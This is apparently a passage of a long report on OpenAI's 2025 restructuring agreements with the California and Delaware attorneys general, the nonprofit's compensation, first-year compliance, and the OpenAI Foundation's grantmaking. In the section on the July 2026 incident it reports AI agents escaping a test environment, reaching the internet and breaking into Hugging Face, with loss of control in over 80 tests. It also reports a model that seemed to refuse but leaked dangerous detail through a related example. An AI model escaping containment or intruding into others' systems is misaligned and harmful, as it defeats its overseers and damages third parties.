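The memorandum also gives the public, donors and OpenAI's employees no right to enforce it. It has no end date, and terminating it requires the written consent of both sides (paragraph 27), so a future OpenAI board can't leave on its own. But the memorandum doesn't require a public hearing or court approval before a future attorney general agrees to release OpenAI.

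### How Delaware's statement compares

Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for almost every term described above. The main exceptions are specific to California, such as the commitments to keep the headquarters there and to use the charity's assets there to benefit Californians.

California's document is an agreement between two parties that names a court for disputes, while Delaware's is a statement of no objection from Attorney General Jennings's office, conditional on the commitments. Jennings, who told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom," can also rely on her general power over Delaware charities. The directors of both boards owe their duties under Delaware law.

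Delaware's and California's terms differ slightly on separate directors. In Jennings's summary, the nonprofit's board must have at least two members who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's paragraph 14 refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit. A newly recruited outsider would therefore meet Delaware's requirement but not a literal reading of California's, although Bonta would have little reason to object.

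Jennings's office said it hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis for its review. The office aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure the nonprofit was treated fairly, including financially.

### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

Critics have faulted the attorneys general most over the financial terms. The nonprofit had a residual claim, meaning a right to what was left after the other owners received their share, and this covered all profits above the 2019 caps. It also held a small capped stake, which OpenAI's lawyers described as payment, at an independently assessed value, for the assets the nonprofit had moved into the for-profit arm.

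In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged these interests for 26% of the PBC's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to more shares). The warrant gives the nonprofit "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI did not disclose the number of shares. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit's shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

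Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps added up to about $272 billion. The table below uses his figure to show what the nonprofit would receive if OpenAI paid out a given total to all its owners. For simplicity, it leaves out the warrant, the small capped stake and any shares that OpenAI sells later.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share with the old caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
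|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit would receive the same amount under both arrangements if OpenAI paid out about $368 billion. It gained from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than that, but it gave up most of a fortune if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once said that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world.

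The blogger thezvi made the angriest version of the objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, putting the public's loss above $250 billion and saying a case could be made for more than $500 billion. Those figures depend on a very optimistic view of OpenAI. A loss of $250 billion implies that the old claim was worth about $380 billion, or three-quarters of the company's valuation at the time. The blogger had in mind a stock market listing at $1 trillion, for which the table gives a loss of $468 billion. The same essay praised the terms on control as "about as good as one can hope for" in a conversion to a PBC.

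Public Citizen proposed another way to set the price in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that to remove the caps, OpenAI should pay at least the difference between $500 billion and what it would be worth if they stayed, and that this might well exceed the $100 billion stake it was then offering. His method gives the nonprofit the whole gain from the change, whereas a buyer and a seller usually split the gain. But the nonprofit could have bargained for most of it, since the caps could not be removed without its consent.

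OpenAI's lawyers had argued in May that it had diverted no charitable assets, because the nonprofit would exchange one set of financial interests for another and keep control. That argument addresses the charge that OpenAI was giving away charitable assets, but not the complaint that it sold a claim for too little. The lawyers also wrote that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the unusual structure, and that those who did invest had insisted on changes.

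If that is right, the table makes the old arrangement look better than it was, because a company with caps might never have paid out $1 trillion. One of thezvi's readers argued that OpenAI would have been worth less than the 26% stake if it couldn't become a normal company. Thezvi had a good reply to the fundraising argument, which was that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps for old ones. Microsoft had invested billions under a cap years earlier, and it came out of the restructuring with about 27% of the company. The deal involved more than the caps, though, because Microsoft gave up some rights in exchange, including its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, as Fortune reported.

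The best argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit could get money sooner. Under the old structure it would have been paid last, perhaps decades from now. Taylor (2025) wrote in OpenAI's announcement of the deal, *Built to benefit everyone*, that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." If a charity exists to make the arrival of AGI go well, money that comes afterwards may be of little use to it.

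The attorneys general said much less about the price than about control. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta gave three reasons for accepting the plan: OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stay in California. Jennings had Moelis analyze the transaction, but neither announcement included an estimate of what the old claim was worth, and the California memorandum relies on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair. Outsiders can't check the value themselves because OpenAI has not published the details of the profit caps. Bonta and Jennings may have had good evidence that a 26% stake was enough, but they have not made it public.

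The attorneys general also rejected Public Citizen's request that the payment go to independent charities. Weissman thought the nonprofit would simply promote the company's interests, and he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain also worried about the nonprofit's warrant, which gives it more shares if the company's value rises tenfold. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, but the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed.

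## The first year of the OpenAI agreement: compliance and outside scrutiny

The financial terms took effect the day the restructuring closed, but OpenAI has to keep its promises about control and safety for years, and outsiders can check only some of them. The most thorough check so far, Not For Private Gain (2026), reviewed 20 commitments that September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed" compliant on eight more, mostly because no sign of a breach had been found. It rated three "potentially noncompliant," and the remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

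The raters work for two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and they thought the restructuring a major loss for the public. Their five favorable ratings are therefore easy to believe. The eight presumptions are worth much less, as the record on some of the quieter commitments shows:

| Commitment | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
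| Let the nonprofit appoint and remove the PBC's directors | The nonprofit still holds the shares that carry this power |
| Publish the OpenAI Charter | It is still on OpenAI's website |
| Meet the attorney general's staff regularly | Nothing about how often they meet or what they discuss |
| Train directors who serve on both boards | No public confirmation |
| Set up three PBC committees of independent directors | No public confirmation that they exist |
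| Reduce risks to teenagers | OpenAI has added protections, but Florida's attorney general has sued, alleging that they are inadequate |

### Two directors out of eleven

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy and later founded ARC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, said he would also join the safety committee and attend the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano also advises the US government's center for testing advanced AI, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI.

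California's paragraph 14 mentions a "current" director, which Christiano was not, but nobody seems to have objected. He has spent his career on AI safety, so he probably serves the paragraph's purpose better than an existing director would have.

In the *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades for the agreement's first year, critics called the appointment the "bare minimum" and suspected it was a public relations move. The deadline forced OpenAI to appoint someone, but the uproar over its security that summer may explain why it chose a safety researcher. Its two previous appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, were named to both boards in July. They run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers.

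Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. They can outvote Christiano and Kolter on anything that goes to the nonprofit's full board, including how much help the nonprofit should demand from the company. Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a major OpenAI customer.

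The agreement requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent. Only three of the nine would qualify if all six of these ties counted against independence, but everyone except Altman would qualify if only employment counted. The PBC's board decides which standard to use and has not published its decision.

### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," and that the committee had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

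This was sworn testimony, so it deserves more weight than a company statement. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter has chaired the committee since 2024, so one or both of the delays may have come before the agreement. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee or that the delays mattered little to them. Holding back a profitable model after a competitor had released a similar one would be a harder test.

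The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive that September. The PBC could be lending staff to the committee under the free-support clause, but the contract governing this help is not public.

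Taylor testified at the same trial that the PBC is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety," and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. He was answering a narrow question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. Still, the description is odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can stop the company from releasing a model.

### The yearly report

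As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first yearly report on progress toward the mission. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the report looks late if the year runs from that date. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" means once per calendar year, which would give it until December 31. The attorney general could ask a judge to settle the point, but the report may be out by then.

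Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain which decisions it treats as safety and security issues, what the committee did before the July incident, and how much money and staff it has. It also asked for confirmation that the nonprofit would keep its powers if OpenAI listed on the stock market, which the company reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to provide any of this.

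### Did OpenAI drop safety from its mission?

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, which was looking at different documents, rated the mission unchanged, although it cited the same news report about the tax returns.

A charity describes its mission on its yearly federal tax return. In its return for 2023, OpenAI described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity," unconstrained by a need for financial return. In its return for 2024, OpenAI omitted the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and described the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity."

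The certificate of incorporation determines the nonprofit's legal purpose. Since an amendment in April 2020, it has stated that the nonprofit's main purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It mentions safety only in describing further work the nonprofit may do, such as supporting efforts to distribute the technology safely. The new tax return is therefore closer to the certificate than the old one was. OpenAI's letter to Bonta (OpenAI, 2025) and *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) use the same wording for the mission.

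OpenAI removed the word from its tax return, but that did not change the mission the agreement protects. The critics would have a stronger complaint about the certificate itself. When the PBC's directors decide a safety issue, they must consider only the mission, and a director could sincerely argue that releasing a risky model early benefits humanity because it speeds up medical research. That argument would be harder to make if the mission required AI to be safe.

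The changes to OpenAI's staff probably matter more than either document. The Report Card counted four safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved over about two years, including the one that prepared for dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. It had already missed several warnings. On June 27 its responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing three days later.

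The agreement's weak point here was the safety committee's access to information. On paper, the committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have asked the company to stop the tests. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Kolter is entitled to the information that the PBC's directors receive, but that would not have helped if managers had not told the directors about the warnings.

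Not For Private Gain cited the incident when it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. A breach would be hard to prove because the rule binds directors, and staff seem to have made the decisions known so far. An attorney general would need evidence that directors knew of the danger and put profit first.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the nonprofit and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI had told Bonta's investigators that it lost control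 of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. He could have brought the same claims against an AI company that had never been a charity. These claims probably suit him better than one under the agreement, which sets no penalties and leaves safety standards vague. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

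The penalties could be small. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the judge counted each person OpenAI misled separately. Any share the nonprofit paid would come out of charitable funds. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties.

The complaint also casts doubt on how much Bonta has learned from the agreement's regular meetings. It accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are allegations, and OpenAI has said that it engaged constructively with his office. But if Bonta needed subpoenas and then a lawsuit to learn what happened, any meetings held under the agreement did not give him enough information.

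Jennings's office in Delaware has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Other states are scrutinizing the company too, though they have no part in the agreement. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding answers from the company.

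### The outsiders who keep watch

None of the groups that monitor OpenAI can enforce the agreement, so they write mainly for the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain may have helped to defeat OpenAI's first restructuring plan in the spring of 2025, but the attorneys general were also pressing OpenAI at the time and claimed the credit. Not For Private Gain has since asked for a second nonprofit-only director, more staff for the safety committee and publication of the committee's contract. OpenAI has appointed the director, as the agreement already required.

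The *OpenAI Report Card* very probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations. The Report Card says the group behind it sent Bonta a letter in May 2026, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced such a letter that month. The coalition asked Bonta to revisit the 2025 deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. It also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras (Russell, *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). According to the Report Card, the contract was worth $20 billion, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

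There is no public sign that Bonta has reopened the deal. But an attorney general could use a complaint like the Cerebras one, because it concerns a specific contract and named people whose interests he can check.

Some of OpenAI's nonprofit critics have interests of their own. The petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits, and California charities would be obvious candidates to receive them. This is a reason to be careful with the critics' estimates of what OpenAI owes the public, but it doesn't affect the number of directors who sit on both boards.

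The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment among the companies it compared, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Anthropic came first in the other five areas and overall. The index came out in the same month that OpenAI disclosed a serious failure in how it ran its own tests. A company can rank above its competitors without keeping its promises, so the index is of limited use for judging compliance. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and took $10 million from Musk in 2015, though it now refuses money from AI companies.

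A complaint by the Midas Project may have encouraged OpenAI to promise less. In February 2026 the group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but replied that the group had misread it, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

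In May OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with the law, and Not For Private Gain found it narrower and weaker than the old one. For example, it mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI also needed a document for European rules, so the complaint may have had nothing to do with the new framework. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives every developer a reason to promise less in it.

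Former employees know more about OpenAI than most of its critics. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to file a brief in Musk's case, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. People who file such a brief can give a judge information and arguments, but they cannot demand evidence or appeal. No court ruled on their argument, because the case was decided on the time limit for suing.

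Insiders have more clearly influenced Bonta's lawsuit. His complaint quotes a warning from current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control." OpenAI can fairly point out that some former employees now work for competitors. But those who kept their OpenAI shares were arguing for limits that could cost them money.

### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI's most aggressive response, shortly before the agreement, was to use the Musk lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, which then had three staff. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. In October 2025 Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Calvin said the company had also asked for his private messages with legislators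 and former OpenAI employees.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Musk's money, because he was a competitor suing to undo its structure and Encode had supported his request for a preliminary injunction. Messages to legislators about a state AI law are much harder to connect with what Musk gave OpenAI in 2016. Even a subpoena that a judge later narrows can cost a three-person group a lot in legal fees. The subpoena did not silence Encode, though, and Calvin was one of the people who rated OpenAI's compliance in September 2026.

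OpenAI has been more conciliatory since the July incident. It published technical and independent reports, and it urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with independent audits and shutdown controls. When Bonta sued, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems during testing, which supports his point, but neither company had signed an agreement with Bonta about how it would make safety decisions.

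On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors should be able to see much that Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI have to guess at. The 2025 agreement does not require OpenAI to let them in, so OpenAI could end the arrangement without breaking any promise to the states. Bonta could change that by making outside assessment a condition of settling his lawsuit.

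## The OpenAI Foundation as a donor: $25 billion promised without a date

The 2025 agreement sets detailed rules on how OpenAI's nonprofit must supervise the company, but Not For Private Gain lists no commitment on how much money the nonprofit must give away. In a tax return obtained by The New York Times, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, valued its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That made it the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

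In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. That December, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience program, later wrote only that the Foundation expects to invest the sum "in the years ahead."

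### What the Foundation has given so far

The $41 million is a tiny fraction of $167 billion, but the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months. It gave out nearly all the money in December 2025, as unrestricted grants to 208 community groups. OpenAI had promised such groups $50 million in July 2025, and the Foundation announced the last $9.5 million in spring 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Foundation therefore kept this small, specific promise within a year.

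In March 2026 Taylor announced a larger target: the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in health, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. Some of this would count toward the $25 billion, so the two figures can't be added. IT之家 reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It therefore met the target almost four months early if approvals count, though its payments were still short of $1 billion. This may just be because it pays large grants in installments, as most funders do.

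The pace matters more for the $25 billion. This table shows how long the Foundation would need at different rates, if every dollar counted toward the commitment and its assets stayed at $167 billion:

| Given per year | Share of assets | Time to reach $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $41 million, as in 2025 | 0.02% | about 610 years |
| $1 billion, as planned in March 2026 | 0.6% | 25 years |
| $8.4 billion, a 5% payout | 5% | 3 years |

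### Why the 5% rule does not apply

A private foundation with $167 billion in investments would have to spend about $8.4 billion a year. If it spent only $1 billion, the tax on the shortfall would be roughly $2.2 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owes no such tax because it is a public charity, a status it gained when donations funded it.

The OpenAI Foundation can remain a public charity despite its wealth because the usual test is based on a charity's income, not its assets. Over a five-year period, at least a third of the charity's support must come from the public or government, or at least 10% if other facts show that it is publicly supported. Neither a rise in the value of its shares nor the profit from selling them counts as support.

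Suppose that over five years the Foundation receives $30 million in donations that all count as public, and sells shares at a profit of $5 billion. The $5 billion doesn't count in the test, so the Foundation passes easily. But if OpenAI also paid it $1 billion in dividends, public donations would be about 3% of its support, and the Foundation would fail.

Failing would limit the Foundation's shareholding as well as raise its required payout. A private foundation and its insiders generally may not hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares. In the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company and the Class N shares, which give it the right to appoint the directors. It would therefore probably have to give up control of OpenAI or find an exception.

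The exemption from the 5% rule makes sense for charities that depend on new donations, because donors can stop giving to one that hoards its money. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't need new donors, so it faces neither the legal minimum nor the donor pressure that is supposed to replace it.

### Why the shares are hard to spend

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the Foundation has to find a buyer or wait for the company's planned listing to turn them into grants. Until then their value is an estimate, and a large sale could push the price down, as the Future of Life Institute found when it sold Buterin's tokens. The $167 billion also includes $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes, and the Foundation may not be able to use those rights for many years. Without them, a 5% payout would be about $7 billion.

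Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety funding from other donors also depends on AI companies going public.

This explains some of the delay but probably not most of it. At the end-of-2025 valuation, $8.4 billion was about 1.6% of OpenAI, and investors have put in billions at a time. The Foundation could sell ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors by keeping its Class N shares, but it would have fewer votes to stop other shareholders from removing one.

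The Foundation may also expect the shares to be worth much more later. Holding them could then pay for more grants, but it risks nearly all of a charity's wealth on one company. It also conflicts with the best argument for the 2025 restructuring, that the nonprofit would get money before AGI arrived. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year. A 25-year schedule makes little sense if he believes this.

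### How much goes to AI safety research

These are the main sums that the Foundation had made public for 2026:

| Program | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million as an initial commitment |
| AI resilience | over $130 million in grants close to final by about June |
| Open health datasets | over $125 million |
| Life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| Community nonprofits | $59.5 million |

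The figure for jobs comes from Inside Philanthropy and the one for datasets from Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*. AI resilience accounts for about a fifth of the total and covers biological threats, cybersecurity, effects on young people, and "AI model safety." Only the last is AI safety research in the usual sense. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, but the Foundation does not appear to have published a list of its model safety grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected $250 million from the Foundation in 2026. The published figures come to only about half of that, even if all four areas count.

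The Foundation's plans for model safety are sensible. It wants to pay for independent testing, industry standards, and research on how to interpret, align and control AI models. But it was still looking for a "founding grantmaker" to develop the program's strategy and find organizations to fund, according to its job notice *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. This person would also help recipients get "AI resources," which presumably means computing power or access to models. These could be very useful to a small institute, but if OpenAI supplied them, the institute would depend on the company for more than money.

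OpenAI has announced one contribution to alignment research, though the money may not be the Foundation's. The grant is to the Alignment Project, an international fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) of the fund's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and several public bodies also contributed, and the fund has named its first 60 recipients. This arrangement gives researchers some protection, because no single company supplies most of the money and a government institute awards the grants.

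### When the funder owns the company under study

Suppose the invented AI safety institute gets $1 million a year from the Foundation to test AI models, and finds that OpenAI's newest model helps users plan cyberattacks. If publishing the result lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion, more than the Foundation planned to give to all causes in a year. The institute would know this when writing its report, and would also know that its grant was up for renewal.

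The Foundation also has reasons to want the report. A serious accident could hurt OpenAI's value far more than an embarrassing test result, and the Foundation's charitable purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity. But these reasons are weaker when the research would benefit the public and hurt OpenAI, for example by supporting a long delay in releasing a model or showing that a competitor's product is safer.

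The best-documented example is a $17.2 million grant to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. One of its teams sequences all the genetic material in samples from wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can detect new pathogens without knowing in advance what to look for. The grant is meant to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. Another SecureBio team tests whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone make a biological weapon.

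SecureBio reported that the grant may pay only for the detection work and puts no limits on what any part of the organization can research, publish or say. The detection and testing teams have separate leaders and budgets. The Foundation approved the grant even after the testing team published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while SecureBio was waiting for the decision. The team found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the information through a closely related example.

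That is encouraging, though it is a single case. The terms don't stop SecureBio from hoping for another grant, and it says that a system able to protect a whole country would need far more money. The problem also predates the Foundation. Companies commonly pay outside groups to test their models, and OpenAI had covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, which is a more direct tie than a grant to a separate team.

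The choice of topics is harder to check than the terms of a grant. The Foundation could promise every recipient complete freedom to publish and still fund mostly work that is unlikely to trouble OpenAI. Better pathogen detection is valuable whichever company's model an attacker might use, but the public learns little from it about how OpenAI behaves. Program staff recommend grants to the Foundation's board, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation turned down a proposal to investigate OpenAI, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

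The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently" of the company. Christiano's appointment makes that claim somewhat more believable for safety research. The Foundation could do more by paying several years of a grant in advance, or by giving money to a pool whose managers choose the recipients. Either would give an institute less reason to worry about renewal.

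### Slow giving, or giving that helps the company

Not For Private Gain called the Foundation's areas of work consistent with its mission and praised some early hires, including Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. It mainly criticized the slow pace of hiring and grantmaking. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California funder, called the first $40.5 million "an embarrassingly small amount," according to Granted AI.

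In August 2026 the Foundation acknowledged that its team was "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. A new funder can reasonably hire before giving away billions, since careless grants can do harm and a small field can't absorb unlimited money. But the Foundation could have given larger sums through established funders while it hired, for example by funding alignment research through the Alignment Project.

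Critics also suspect that some of the giving serves OpenAI, the company. Catherine Bracy, founder of the advocacy group TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program." In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying their share from company funds. If OpenAI would have paid anyway, the Foundation's money only saved the company an expense.

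The community grants are a weaker example. The second round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits to explore uses of AI, and those grants could create customers for OpenAI. But the money is unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's tools or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

The Foundation could lose a much larger sum under OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. At the end-of-2025 valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $27 billion, more than the entire $25 billion commitment. If the Foundation supplied the shares, a charity would bear a cost that all of the company's owners should share.

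Zaremba explained the wide spending by writing that OpenAI's early team thought making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, but the Foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem. He wants protections for AI similar to the testing laboratories, wiring codes and circuit breakers that made electricity safe. He added that AI companies already invest heavily in model safety. That is a fair reason not to duplicate their research, but also a reason to fund independent checks on it, which companies can't credibly provide for themselves.

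### Who could enforce the commitment

Probably nobody could make the Foundation spend $25 billion by any particular date. A charity that has been promised a gift can sometimes sue the donor, but the Foundation named no recipient when it announced the sum and was describing how it planned to use its own money. A recipient with a signed grant agreement is in a better position. SecureBio, for example, could try to enforce its $17.2 million grant.

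The attorneys general already supervise all $167 billion as charitable property, so the announcement gave them little new to enforce. The board may generally change its plans as long as the new ones fit the Foundation's purposes. An attorney general could argue that the directors breached their duties by holding so much money for decades, but judges usually give directors wide discretion over when to spend. Bonta might instead claim that the announcement misled the public, but he would need evidence that it was misleading when OpenAI made it, and slow progress alone wouldn't prove that.

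The attorneys general could have asked for a schedule before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. A promise to give $2.5 billion a year for ten years would have required only about 1.5% of the Foundation's end-of-2025 assets each year, and a court could easily have checked whether the Foundation had paid. Without a schedule, the commitment becomes enforceable only as the Foundation signs agreements with recipients. The sums it had announced for health and AI resilience in 2026 came to about $355 million, or 1.4% of the $25 billion.

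## Pledges to give later: OpenAI's founders, Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic

Nobody can sue for the $25 billion the OpenAI Foundation pledged, partly because the Foundation named no recipient. If a donor names a charity and then backs out, the charity sometimes has a legal claim. Whether a charity can enforce a pledge now matters for more than $100 billion in shares, which the seven founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have said they will give away.

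### When a charity can collect

American courts normally enforce a promise only if the person who made it got something in exchange. A promised gift seems to fail that test by definition, but judges have often tried hard to find an exchange when the recipient was a charity.

The classic example is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. Mary Yates Johnston had promised the college $5,000, payable after her death, for a memorial fund in her name to educate future ministers. She paid $1,000 early, then told the college she was withdrawing the promise. After she died, the college sued her estate for the rest and won. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the college had taken on a duty to maintain the memorial when it accepted the $1,000, which made the arrangement an exchange.

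A charity can also win by showing that it relied on the promise, for example by signing a building contract. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying man told his rabbi, in front of witnesses, that he would give the synagogue $25,000. The synagogue put the sum in its budget and planned to turn a storage room into a library named after him. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled for his estate because he had asked for nothing in return and the budget entry showed only that the synagogue hoped to be paid.

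Section 90(2) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law, makes a charitable pledge binding even without proof that the charity relied on it. Iowa's highest court adopted this rule in 1974, in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co.*, and enforced a company's written promise of $15,000 to a new college. Few other states have adopted it.

Suppose a donor promises to give the invented AI safety institute $1 million next year, and the institute tells the donor that it is signing a $200,000 lease because of the promise. If the donor backs out, the institute can argue in most states that it relied on the promise. It may recover only the $200,000, since judges can limit the award to what fairness requires. In Iowa, the institute would have a good claim even without the lease. If the donor had written that the pledge was "not legally binding," the institute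 would probably lose in every state.

### OpenAI's first billion

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its funders had committed $1 billion. It named the funders as Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. It said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

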